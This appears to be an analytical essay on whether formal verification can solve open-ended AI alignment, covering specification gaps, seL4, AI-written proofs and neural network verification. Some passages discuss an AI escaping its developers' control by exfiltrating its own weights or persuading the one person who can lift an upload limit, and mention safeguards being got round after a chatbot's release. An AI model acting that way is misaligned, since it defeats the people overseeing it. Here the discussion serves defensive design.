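# Whether Formal Theory Can Solve Open-Ended AI Alignment Problems

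## What a formal result promises, and why alignment is hard to state

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend, or in line with what people value. Those are two different aims, and there are more. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, uses the philosopher Iason Gabriel's list of what a system might follow: a person's instructions, intentions, preferences, interests or values. If someone asks an assistant to book the cheapest flight, and the cheapest journey has three changes and a night on an airport floor, booking it would follow the instruction but probably not the intention.

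Researchers haven't settled which of these to aim for. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with the head of the Alignment Research Center, Patel (2026) describes the goal as a superintelligence (a system far more capable than people) that does what we ask the way we mean it. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) says alignment is about "robust reasonable compliance" and has nothing to do with loving humanity.

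On any of these readings, alignment is an open-ended problem, meaning nobody can fully write down its goal, setting or test for success in advance. Running errands for strangers on the internet without harming anyone is open-ended, unlike sorting a list of names. The strangers will ask for things that no designer thought of, and people will disagree about whether a given outcome counted as harm.

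A formal approach states a problem in exact mathematical terms, then proves results about it or gives an algorithm with proved properties. Formal work on alignment now includes a good deal of mathematics. Roth's autumn 2026 graduate course, *Mathematical Foundations of AI Alignment*, ranges from Arrow's theorem (no rule for combining people's rankings of three or more options meets all of a short list of reasonable conditions) to games in which a machine decides whether to let a person switch it off.

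Formal proof is attractive because, as *Intent Formalization* (2026) explains, it covers all of a program's inputs, while testing checks only finitely many. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of release. It also gives an example of theory improving safety. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. Agreement about what a bridge was supposed to do made this progress easier.

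### Stating, proving, applying

Any formal approach has three steps: state the problem exactly, prove something about the statement, and apply the result to the real system. Binary search, the standard way to find an item in a sorted list, is a small example of all three.

The first step is to write a specification, an exact statement of what a system must or must not do. Here, the specification is that, given a list in ascending order and a value, the program must return the value's position or report that the value is absent. The program keeps two markers, low and high, looks at the entry halfway between them, and discards the half that can't contain the value. The proof uses the fact that in every round, if the value is in the list, it lies between the markers. The stretch between them keeps shrinking, so the program must stop, and its answer is right when it does.

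That proof is correct, but *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) recounts that the version in Java's standard libraries had a bug that went unnoticed for nine years, because it appeared only with very large lists. To find the halfway point, the program added low and high, and an ordinary Java integer can't go above 2,147,483,647. Beyond that, the sum wraps round to a negative number. The proof concerned whole numbers, which have no upper limit, but the program used integers that do. So the third step failed even though the first two were sound. Attackers can cause the same kind of failure on purpose. Dalrymple and colleagues mention formally verified systems that people hacked through the physical properties of the hardware.

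The second step can also fail, because mathematicians make mistakes and some true statements have no proof that anyone can find in reasonable time. But this step has changed more than the others. A proof assistant, such as Lean or Rocq, is a program that checks every step of a formal proof. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports that AI models became good at writing such proofs in late 2025. Nobody needs to trust the model, since the proof assistant rejects a wrong proof whoever wrote it.

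The costs have also dropped. *Import AI 478* (Clark, 2026) reports that Resolution, a nonprofit founded in 2026 to work on alignment theory, used AI agents to formalise a major theorem of algebraic geometry in about a week. The agents wrote some 600,000 lines of Lean for an estimated $135,000. *Riemann is Good News For Alignment* (Snider, 2026) reports that a month later the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis and wrote the proof up in Lean.

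None of this helps if the theorem is the wrong one. A checker only compares a proof with a written statement, so it can't detect when the statement differs from what its writer meant. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* therefore urges more care than ever in reviewing specifications, and *Intent Formalization* identifies the lack of specifications as a key bottleneck.

### The specification gap

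Suppose a programmer specifies sorting as "the output is in ascending order". A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification. The difference between what a specification requires and what people wanted is called the specification gap. In this case, also requiring the output to contain the same items as the input closes the gap.

Dalrymple and colleagues consider how to specify that a chatbot never gives harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on the person and their circumstances, so the specification needs a detailed mathematical description of the world. The specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but then somebody would have to extract beliefs from an opaque system. "Harm" is also vague, and competent speakers disagree about edge cases.

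The usual workaround is a proxy, something measurable that correlates with harm in ordinary cases. Proxies are subject to Goodhart's law, the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Geoffrey Irving, Resolution's chief scientist, gave an example from the board game Go in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. A program trained for long enough to beat one opponent of fixed strength will learn tricks that work on that opponent but lose badly to a strong player. In this example, beating the opponent is the proxy for playing well. A system that optimises harder needs a more accurate specification.

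Großmann thinks better wording alone would not close the gap. People have to decide what the target should be, then find out what humans actually want and what an action will lead to. The target may also change as they do this, partly because AI systems influence the people whose values define it. He imagines a system that helps a drug company optimise a protein interaction. The work is harmless until a new pathogen appears that relies on a closely related interaction. Even a perfect understanding of the company's intentions would not have revealed this risk.

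Gabriel and Geoff Keeling reply that AI could be aligned with principles that come out of a fair process, so nobody would have to find the one correct set of values. Großmann finds this more plausible but answers that someone must then define a fair process. Dalrymple and colleagues point out, more practically, that many useful specifications are narrow. One can specify safe driving for a whole car without specifying what it means to recognise a pedestrian correctly, and one can specify a DNA synthesiser that cannot make certain pathogens. That seems right, and it covers a lot of valuable engineering. But it replaces the open-ended problem with a closed one, because the synthesiser's specification covers only the pathogens that somebody thought to list.

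### Goals as numbers and goals in weights

Theorists usually write down a goal by assigning a number, called a utility, to each possible outcome. An action's expected utility is the average of these numbers, weighted by how probable the action makes each outcome. Suppose a delivery robot can take the main road, with a 90% chance of arriving on time (utility 10) and a 10% chance of a long jam (utility −20). The expected utility is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7. The back road always gets it there slightly late, with utility 6, so the robot should take the main road. If the chance of a jam rises to 20%, the main road's expected utility drops to 4 and the robot should take the back road. Much of the theory of rational choice studies agents that always pick the option with the highest expected utility. None of the utilities in this example reflects the robot's effect on cyclists, so a specification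 gap could arise there.

With a real robot of this kind, people could at least read the table of utilities and argue about it. Current language models have no such table. Developers start with a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. They train it to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing, using an algorithm that repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the correct fragment more likely. The resulting system can continue almost any text but has no particular tendency to be helpful, so developers train it further. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, and the algorithm shifts the weights towards the kind they prefer. In Constitutional AI, a model supplies much of that feedback by applying written principles. Developers also reward success on tasks with checkable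 answers, such as programming problems. The code for all this specifies the network's structure and the rule for changing the weights, but not the model's goals. Whatever goals the model ends up with are spread across the weights.

*Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, a 2026 newsletter essay, likens the process to training a dog with treats, and adds that a company that calls its model aligned is reporting a judgement, without proof. Such judgements can go wrong, as Irving illustrates with Sparrow, a model his colleagues at DeepMind trained around 2022 to answer factual questions without saying anything racist. It did fairly well. After they trained it on some poetry, its factual answers stayed clean, but it readily wrote horrible racist poems. Irving allows that stronger models may well apply what they learn in one domain to another more reliably, but he wouldn't rely on it much.

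This makes the third step harder for AI than it was for binary search. The binary search program was a few lines long, and a person could compare it with the proof. A theorem about agents that maximise expected utility applies to a language model only if the model behaves like such an agent, which is an empirical question.

### Four jobs for a theorem

Whether a formal result is adequate depends on what people want from it. It can guarantee how a system behaves, provide a target to build towards, show that something is impossible, or clarify a confused concept.

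A guarantee has to meet the strictest standard. In practice, every guarantee is a conditional guarantee, a proved claim that holds only if stated assumptions about the system and the world are true. It is adequate when those assumptions hold for the system people run and the specification covers the harms they care about. Resolution's founding post describes the ideal as a proof, completed before anyone builds a superintelligence, that it would be safe, but Resolution expects to settle for much less.

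Resolution instead pursues something closer to a target. It hopes to prove that certain training methods would reduce the chance of unsafe behaviour to a tolerable level, given enough data and training time and some assumptions about how training goes. It then wants to make real training match those assumptions as closely as possible, even if they never strictly hold. A target is adequate if getting closer to it makes systems safer. That needs separate evidence, because some theorems' conclusions fail when a premise is even slightly false.

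Impossibility results can be useful even when no one knows how to build a safe system. Reed, who interviewed Irving, writes that showing a fundamental obstacle to an alignment method could justify slowing down or ruling out a dangerous training procedure. For that, the result must apply to the systems people would actually build. Großmann relies on several theorems about how hard verification is, but grants that they describe the worst case and may not apply to restricted systems. Still, a warning can rest on a cruder model than a guarantee can, provided the simplifications all favour the method. A method that fails under favourable assumptions is unlikely to succeed under more realistic ones.

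Formalising a problem may clarify it even without a theorem. *Escaping the Quicksand* (2026), which concerns ordinary software, observes that a precise specification forces its writer to consider every case, and that this tends to expose open questions about what people intended. Many concepts in AI need similar clarification. Asked whether a misbehaving model is intrinsically evil or only playing a role, Irving answered, "I don't know what those words mean". Soares (2016), in *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory*, imagines a world that invented aeroplanes before calculus. Its engineers could fly, but they would have lacked the terms to plan a trip to the moon.

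The favourite precedent is cryptography. RESI, an institute that the cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan founded with the AI researcher Adam Tauman Kalai, recalls that people once designed ciphers ad hoc and patched them after they were broken, until researchers defined security exactly and built schemes that met the definitions. Such a definition works if it captures what people already cared about. A cryptographer can say fairly exactly what an eavesdropper must not learn, but it is uncertain whether "harm" can be defined as "secure" was.

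### How much a guarantee is worth

For the first of these jobs there is a simple way to keep score. Let H stand for harm, and A for the proof's assumptions all being true. Harm can come about with the assumptions true or with at least one of them false, so

P(H) = P(H | A) × P(A) + P(H | not A) × P(not A),

where P(H | A) is the probability of harm given that the assumptions hold. Suppose the proof shows that P(H | A) is at most e, and the assumptions fail with probability d. P(A) can't exceed 1, so the first product is at most e. P(H | not A) can't exceed 1 either, so the second is at most d. The total chance of harm is therefore at most e + d.

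If a proof has e = 0.000001 and its assumptions are 95% likely to be true, so that d = 0.05, the bound is 0.050001. Improving the proof a thousandfold, to e = 0.000000001, lowers the bound to 0.050000001, a reduction of about 0.002 per cent. Lowering d from 0.05 to 0.04 would reduce the bound by about ten thousand times as much.

The specification gap is also part of d. If the specification leaves out a kind of harm, the proof limits violations of the specification, which are not the same as H. The value of d also grows with time. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a world model that may be wrong with probability ε at each step. If a policy is proved safe over n steps, we can then be at least (1 − ε)ⁿ confident that it is safe. For ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000, that lower bound is about 37%.

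Nobody can measure d precisely. Ord and colleagues used retractions of scientific papers to get a rough figure, citing an estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the top ones. A second, independent argument helps, because if each argument fails with probability 0.05, both fail with probability 0.0025. But two proofs that share a specification aren't independent in this sense, since an error in the specification can undermine both.

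The actual risk may be well below the ceiling of e + d, because a false assumption doesn't always cause harm. Many Java programs ran for nine years without being given a list long enough to break them. Ord and colleagues give the example of a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure but still small. Likewise, if harm follows only one time in a hundred when the assumptions fail, the 5% ceiling above shrinks to about 0.05%. The proof puts no limit on that one in a hundred, so the limit has to come from tests, monitoring and backup safeguards, or from somebody's judgement.

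## Verified software: the seL4 kernel and the libraries proved by Claude

Formal methods have their best record in ordinary software. Chip makers publish what each instruction does, and some of the most important properties are easy to state, for instance that a program never writes outside its own memory. So the chance that an assumption behind the proof is false (d, in the bound given earlier) can be fairly small. If proofs couldn't give strong guarantees for ordinary software, there would be little hope of getting them for AI models.

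### Proving a program correct

A correctness proof needs a mathematical model of the machine. The model describes the contents of memory and the registers (the few slots a processor works on directly) at a given moment, and has a rule for how each instruction changes them. In the model, running a program means applying these rules one after another, so people can prove theorems about it as they would about any other mathematical process.

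Suppose a program copies a message into a buffer, a stretch of memory 64 bytes long. The program stops if the message's length, n, is more than 64. Otherwise it copies the bytes one at a time, using a counter i that runs from 0 to n − 1. The specification is that every write lands inside the buffer, at a position from 0 to 63. We can prove this for every possible message. The program writes only when n is at most 64, and i is always less than n, so i is at most 63.

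Without the length check, the proof would fail because nothing would keep n down to 64, and the step that failed would point to the bug. A 65-byte message would overwrite whatever lies next to the buffer. Attackers use overflows like this to take over computers. Attempting a proof is therefore a good way to find bugs, even when the attempt fails.

Real proofs are too long to check by eye, so a proof assistant checks them with a small core program that every step must pass. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that this checker is itself verified, which makes it virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past it.

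Even so, a specification gap can remain. Suppose someone wants to verify a program that compresses files and later restores them. A natural specification is that restoring a compressed file always gives back the original, but a program that leaves every file unchanged also meets it. No program could meet the specification if it also required every compressed file to be shorter than the original. There are 2ⁿ files of n bits and only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter ones, so at least two files would share a compressed version, and the program couldn't restore both. People want a program that shrinks the kinds of files they have, and somebody has to specify which files those are before anyone can prove that a program shrinks them.

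### seL4 and the hacked helicopter

seL4 is a microkernel, a minimal version of the core of an operating system. It controls which programs can use which memory and devices, so everything else on the computer relies on it to keep programs apart. Its developers, the Sydney research group Trustworthy Systems, give its size as 8,700 lines of the programming language C plus 600 lines of assembly, which is close to raw machine instructions. Their original proof covered 7,500 of the lines of C. It ran to 200,000 lines in the proof assistant Isabelle, or about 27 for every line verified, and would make a stack of paper half a metre high.

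The whole seL4 project, including design and programming, took about 25 person-years. Only 11 or 12 of those went into proving the kernel itself, and much of the rest into tools and proof libraries.

The group proved functional correctness, which means that the C code always behaves as specified in an abstract description of the kernel. This implies that the kernel never crashes, but it is a much stronger property. Lin (2026) points out in *Paper Notes* that the 2009 proof assumed correct hardware and a correct compiler (the program that translates C into machine instructions). Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* how the group later removed the assumption about the compiler by proving that the kernel's binary code does what the C code means. The group also proved that the kernel correctly enforces restrictions on which programs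 may access what.

A US military research programme called HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems) tested whether this sort of work keeps attackers out. Fisher explains in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that researchers developed their tools on an open-source quadcopter, and that specialists then applied them to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird helicopter. Professional hackers attacked the vehicles before and after the tools were applied. According to DARPA, which ran the programme, the hackers could take over the original systems remotely. At the end of the programme, they attacked the helicopter in flight with two test pilots on board, and got into some subsystems but couldn't affect flight safety. DARPA later took the quadcopter to the hacker convention DEF CON, where nobody broke its defences, according to *seL4 defeats DEF CON hackers*, a post on the project's own forum.

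The engineers verified only a small part of the software on these aircraft and used it to confine the rest. This made the job feasible, and it is the feature that most interests people who want to contain AI systems. Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017) quotes one of the engineers as saying that hackers might still disrupt the quadcopter's cameras over Wi-Fi, but could not reach the flight controls or the encryption.

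HACMS is good evidence because the attackers could exploit any false assumption they found behind the proofs. However, they were looking for ways to take control of the vehicle. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) observes that HACMS did not consider how seemingly benign commands could make an aircraft fail. If a properly authenticated operator orders a manoeuvre that ends in a crash, every verified component may have worked as specified.

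### 239 proofs in a few weeks

Hardly anyone could afford verification at what seL4 cost. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a far cheaper project, in which Anthropic worked with Theorem, a formal methods company, and used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, the shared components that programmers use to build other software.

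The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs fuzz tests on open-source code. A fuzz test feeds a program huge numbers of semi-random inputs and watches for crashes. Each test has an entry point, the code that passes the input to the library. The team turned each test's expected behavior into a statement about all inputs up to a certain size. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that for 239 entry points, and any input under 64 megabytes, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers wrote into the code). Claude wrote the proofs, Rocq's core checked them, and the work took a few weeks.

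Using fuzz tests was a clever way around the shortage of specifications, because the tests developers had written over the years already recorded a good deal about what their code must not do. But the resulting property is much weaker than seL4's, since a library that exits without reading its input would satisfy it.

News reports disagree about how much Claude wrote. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives one figure, while *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) mentions "a billion lines of Rocq". The lower figure is almost certainly right. A Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), also gives a total of 180 million lines, and adds that the proof for a compiled program of 18,000 instructions took about 600,000. At that rate, 239 proofs would total 143 million lines,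 which is fairly close to 180 million. A total of a billion would require an average of more than four million lines per proof. Even the lower total is 900 times the length of the seL4 proof, but length doesn't make a proof better, and these proofs cover simpler claims.

Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. According to OpenNET, one was a buffer overflow in libexpat, an XML parsing library, and others were logic errors. Where Claude had to change the code, the proof covers only the repaired version, so people still running the old one can't rely on it. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is publishing the specifications Claude failed to prove, along with the proofs for code that needed no changes, and has invited others to check the work.

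The team also tried for stronger properties. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows the published standard. It also wrote an interpreter for a subset of Python, with a proof that the interpreter matches the semantics of CPython, the version most people use. The team then ran more than 1.7 million random programs through both. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the disagreements, up to about 850, were all edge cases the team already knew about. The comparison was presumably useful even if the proof was sound, because the proof related the interpreter to a written account of how Python behaves, and only tests could show whether that account fits the Python people have on their computers.

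The model covers only programs that run as a single thread with a fixed amount of memory, on Linux and a RISC-V processor. OpenNET lists errors from multithreading (several parts of a program running at once), dynamic linking (loading library code while the program runs) and misbehaving hardware as remaining risks. Most laptops and servers don't use RISC-V chips, and a compiler produces different instructions for each kind of chip, so a proof about the RISC-V version of a program doesn't carry over to the version they run.

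That last limit may not hold for long. A week later, in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) presented what he believes is the first published machine-checked proof covering a whole Linux process on x86, the chip design in most PCs, which is harder to model than RISC-V. In November, a Google team completed a more ambitious proof on the chip design that phones use. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) had AI agents prove key security properties of the unmodified library behind the messaging app Signal. One of these properties is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals the current keys still can't read earlier messages.

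### Bugs in verified systems

Keles is enthusiastic about formal verification, but says the label "formally verified" gives him little confidence in a system because people use it to mean so many different things. Often they mean that only part of the system has a proof, and the bugs turn up in another part. One programmer fuzzed a verified Lean implementation of zlib and found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that all Lean programs need in order to run. The original seL4 proof likewise left out the assembly code and the 1,200 lines that boot the kernel.

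Hardware can violate a proved guarantee even when every line of code has been verified. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses the same rows of memory so rapidly that bits flip in neighbouring rows, including rows that belong to other programs. In the usual model of a machine, reading one address never changes another, so a proof can show that a program never writes to another program's memory, yet running the program can still change that memory.

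Some programs do exactly what their specification requires and are still wrong. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines a logic bug as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how the software should work. An online shop that accepts the same voucher twice has such a bug. The bug doesn't cause a crash, so a proof that the software never crashes doesn't rule it out, and automated tools rarely notice it. The researchers tried four ways of using language models to find logic bugs, and the simplest worked best. AI can therefore help find these bugs, but a proof can rule them out only once someone has made the implicit rules explicit.

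Verified software is still less buggy than ordinary software. The seL4 project's website cites a study that used random test programs to look for errors that make C compilers produce wrong code. One of the compilers, CompCert, comes with a functional correctness proof. The researchers tested it for about six years of processor time and could not find any such errors in its latest version, though they found them in every other compiler they tested. This is about as direct a measurement of a proof's value as anyone is likely to get. It also fits with the results of HACMS, where attackers made progress only in the unverified parts.

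### Cheap proofs and expensive specifications

*Specifications Don't Exist*, an essay by Mike Dodds of the verification company Galois, begins, "Some things are difficult, and some things are merely expensive." Writing proofs now looks merely expensive. In 2025, Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, could complete many complex proof steps but needed an expert to manage the project. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one person with consumer AI subscriptions took five weeks to build a system with some degree of verification at every layer, from the application down to a chip design ready for manufacture. That person was a formal methods specialist, and the paper doesn't claim that others could do the same.

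Faster proofs change which software is worth verifying. When a proof took person-years, programmers were reluctant to change the code afterwards, since a small change might mean redoing much of the work. If a new proof takes days, they can keep improving the code. The need for proofs is also growing. Gavran (2026) points out in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* that people understand less of a program when an AI agent wrote it, so they need some other reason to trust it.

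Gavran's title refers to an objection that the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis made famous in the 1970s. They argued that mathematicians trust a theorem because colleagues read the proof, argue about it and use it in their own work. Nobody would do that for thousands of dull pages about a program, so such proofs would never earn the same trust. Proof assistants have largely answered this objection. The Claude proofs are longer than anyone could read, but a proof assistant can check them without a human reader.

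But the objection still applies to specifications, because a checker has nothing to compare them with. The 6.5 million lines of proof about Signal rest on about 26,000 lines of specification and machine model that people have to trust. Printed like the seL4 proof, those 26,000 lines would fill some 450 pages, and a mistake on any page could make the theorem mean something other than what it seems to mean.

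Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, discuss a case with little human review. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, used a couple of short prompts to have a Claude model formalise one of Anthropic's own software packages, which led to 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus agree that the bugs were real and the result was good news, but say that a run like this doesn't yet establish whether the code is correct. When a model decides what a program is for and then proves that the program does it, an initial misunderstanding can go uncorrected. They think the bottleneck has moved to specifications, models of the system and the choice of assumptions.

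AI already does some of this work. Chaudhuri and colleagues used an agent to draft the Signal specifications, with people guiding it. An AI system could also look for silly programs that a draft specification permits, like the compressor that leaves files unchanged, and show them to the people in charge. That would catch many mistakes, but someone would still have to judge whether each example is acceptable. Hardly anyone would disagree about buffer overflows, which is a large part of why verification has gone so well in this field.

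### The computers that AI runs on

AI models run on ordinary software, and these methods could verify much of it. In 2026 RAND, a US research organisation, studied whether formal methods "could meaningfully secure the infrastructure on which artificial intelligence runs", as Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) puts it. RAND has also paid for a trial. Galois' *High Voltage* describes a plan to verify about 1,200 lines of the Linux kernel much faster than people could by hand. These lines set up connections for WireGuard, a system for encrypted networking. Keystone, a project with funding from the British agency ARIA, is working on the software that serves language models to users. One reason for choosing this software, according to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, is that several customers' queries may share a processor and have to stay separate.

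*AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests guarantees aimed more directly at AI. Verified network software could ensure that a machine, or an AI agent on it, never uploads more than a set amount of data. Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte and the limit is one gigabyte a day. Copying the weights out through that network would then take at least 1,000 days, whether the thief was a foreign intelligence service or the model itself. The paper also proposes verified logs, so that an investigator could be sure the record was complete and unaltered.

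Such guarantees would be valuable because an AI system that tried to escape its developers' control would have fewer software flaws to exploit, and people would be more likely to notice the attempt. The limit on uploads only requires counting bytes, so a specification can express it exactly without a theory of the model's goals or a definition of harm.

For the same reason, the limit does nothing to align the model. A gigabyte a day is enough for bad advice, or for a persuasive lie to the one person who can raise the limit. The verified network would deliver these messages intact, much as a verified flight computer would carry out a foolish order from an authorised operator. Confinement also works less well the more people want from a system. A helicopter can fly safely while its cameras are under attack, but an AI assistant that couldn't influence anyone's decisions would be useless.

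The software that runs a model treats the model's weights as input data, just as libexpat treats an XML file. A proof that this software never crashes or leaks one customer's data to another must hold for any weights. Such a proof is valuable for security because it would protect people even from a hostile model. But because it holds equally for a helpful model and a treacherous one, telling them apart by proof would require a theorem about the weights themselves.

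## Proving properties of trained neural networks

Any theorem about a model's weights has to start from the simple arithmetic that uses them. A network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed function. In many networks this function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The code can fit on a page, and proving that it does this arithmetic correctly would be routine.

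It is much harder to prove anything about what the network does with those weights. The proof about the 64-byte buffer relied crucially on the length check, a line that a programmer wrote for that purpose. A trained network has no such line. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes networks as programs that emerge from data, with no direct human guidance on how to do the computation. If a network never gives a certain bad answer, the reason lies somewhere in thousands or billions of learned numbers, and no designer can point to it. So researchers mostly write verifiers that calculate what the network can output over a whole range of inputs, rather than look for a reason that a person could follow.

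### Bounds and cases

Suppose a network has one input, x, between −1 and 1, and two units. The first unit computes max(0, x), the second computes max(0, −x), and the output y is their sum. How large can y get?

The method that requires the least computation is to bound each unit separately. Each unit outputs a value between 0 and 1, so y is at most 2. This is the simplest form of bound propagation, in which a verifier passes such ranges from each layer to the next. The bound is correct but too loose, because y could reach 2 only if both units output 1 at once, and the first does so only when x = 1 and the second only when x = −1. This method would therefore fail to prove a specification that y never exceeds 1.5.

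We could instead split the problem into two cases. If x is 0 or more, the second unit outputs 0, so y = x, which is at most 1. If x is negative, the first unit outputs 0, so y = −x, which is also at most 1. The true maximum is therefore 1.

Each unit in the network can be on or off. Once the state of every unit is fixed, the network is a linear function, which standard algorithms handle quickly. But a network with k units can have up to 2ᵏ combinations of states. Ten units give up to 1,024 combinations, and 300 units give up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

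Better bounds can avoid much of this splitting. When a ReLU's input z lies between −1 and 1, its output never rises above the straight line (z + 1)/2. For our two units, this gives

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1.

The x's cancel because the lines keep track of how both units depend on the same x, so we get the exact maximum without splitting. But at x = 0 the lines allow y to be as high as 1 when it is really 0, and such errors can build up in a deep network.

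Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, describe how leading verifiers combine bounds with splitting, a method called branch and bound. The verifier first computes bounds for the whole range of inputs. If they don't settle the question, it picks a unit that could be on or off and computes tighter bounds for each case. It stops splitting a case once the bounds prove the property for that case. Many units need no splitting because the bounds show they are always on or always off. Some verifiers also record impossible combinations, such as both of our units being on at once, and skip every case that contains one. Graphics processors can work through thousands of the remaining cases in parallel.

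These tricks may not always work. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that the problem is NP-complete, meaning it belongs to a large family of problems that no known algorithm always solves quickly. Still, enough computing would always produce an answer, which isn't true of some questions about arbitrary programs.

### Collision avoidance for drones

Katz and colleagues also supplied the field's best-known example, ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. One version looked up its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, a worrying size for certified aircraft hardware. Engineers therefore tried replacing the table with 45 neural networks totaling less than three megabytes. Each network had 300 ReLU units. Its five inputs were the distance and direction to the other aircraft, that aircraft's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scored five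 possible pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network could still give bad advice somewhere between the tested points.

The researchers wrote ten properties and checked them with their verifier, Reluplex. It proved four properties of single networks, taking 5 to 50 hours for each. The results for the other six are below.

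| Property | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| With an intruder directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | Both proved on all 42 networks tested | 8 and 3.5 hours |
| With a distant, much slower intruder, the score for "clear of conflict" stays on the good side of a threshold | Proved on 41 networks, ran out of time on 4 | 110 hours for the proofs |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score | Proved on 1 network, false on 35 | 23 hours |
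| With a large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | Ran out of time on the 1 network tested | – |
| With a large vertical separation and previous advice of "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | False on the 1 network tested | 11 hours |

The 110-hour job took about 1.5 million splits across 41 networks, a tiny fraction of the cases that 300 units allow. Splitting on about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle the rest.

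The last failure in the table was a real fault. The network disagreed with the lookup table it was meant to replace, as simulations had already suggested, and the researchers said retraining would address it. The 35 other failures were acceptable behavior, and the specification needed correcting instead. The networks tended to repeat their previous advice, so after advising a turn they could score "clear of conflict" worst even when the intruder was far away.

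Even the successful proofs had limits. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed, and the researchers acknowledged that their safeguards against rounding errors did not guarantee a correct result. The properties also concerned only the advice, and the researchers left for future work whether two aircraft that followed it would avoid a collision.

The Reluplex paper also tested local robustness, which has since become the most widely studied property in the field. A network is locally robust at an input if no change smaller than a chosen size alters its answer. Interest in this property grew out of the discovery that pixel changes that people can't see could fool even very accurate image classifiers. At one of the five points tested, Reluplex found a change of at most 0.05 to the inputs that altered the network's advice, and proved that no change of up to 0.025 would do so.

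### How large a network can be

Verifiers have become much faster since then. Some of the ACAS Xu checks originally ran for days, but in the 2026 edition of VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, each had a limit of 116 seconds. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182 others (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). It had also won in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The runner-up in 2026, less than 3% behind on points, was a new verifier that two researchers had built in two months with Claude Code.

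That success rate is weak evidence about networks in general, since the teams vote on which sets of questions make up the main track. Most of the networks are also small. Those for ACAS Xu have about 13,000 parameters (learned numbers) each, and many of the image classifiers have a few million. The largest, an image classifier called VGG-16, has 138 million, and the 18 questions about it involve changes ranging from a single pixel to the whole image. Size alone is a poor predictor of difficulty, because most units may stay on or stay off when only one pixel changes. The competition's vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models, have fewer than 80,000 parameters. Their designers shrank them because this type of network is hard to verify.

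The largest language model that anyone seems to have checked from input to output is the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019), which has 124 million parameters. A language model turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a list of numbers. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked whether GPT-2's most likely next token would stay the same if each of these numbers shifted by up to 0.002. They proved that it would for 45 of 50 samples when comparing only the 20 most likely tokens, and for 20 of 50 when comparing the whole vocabulary.

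This is an impressive technical advance, but the certificates cover very little. A shift of 0.002 is only about 7% of the distance to the nearest different token, so the certified region around a text contains no other text that a user could type. The certificates also aren't quite proofs. The researchers call them sound, but in these end-to-end checks they estimated one source of error by sampling and doubled the estimate for safety. Their search found no counterexamples, but an unsampled point with a large enough error could still break the bound.

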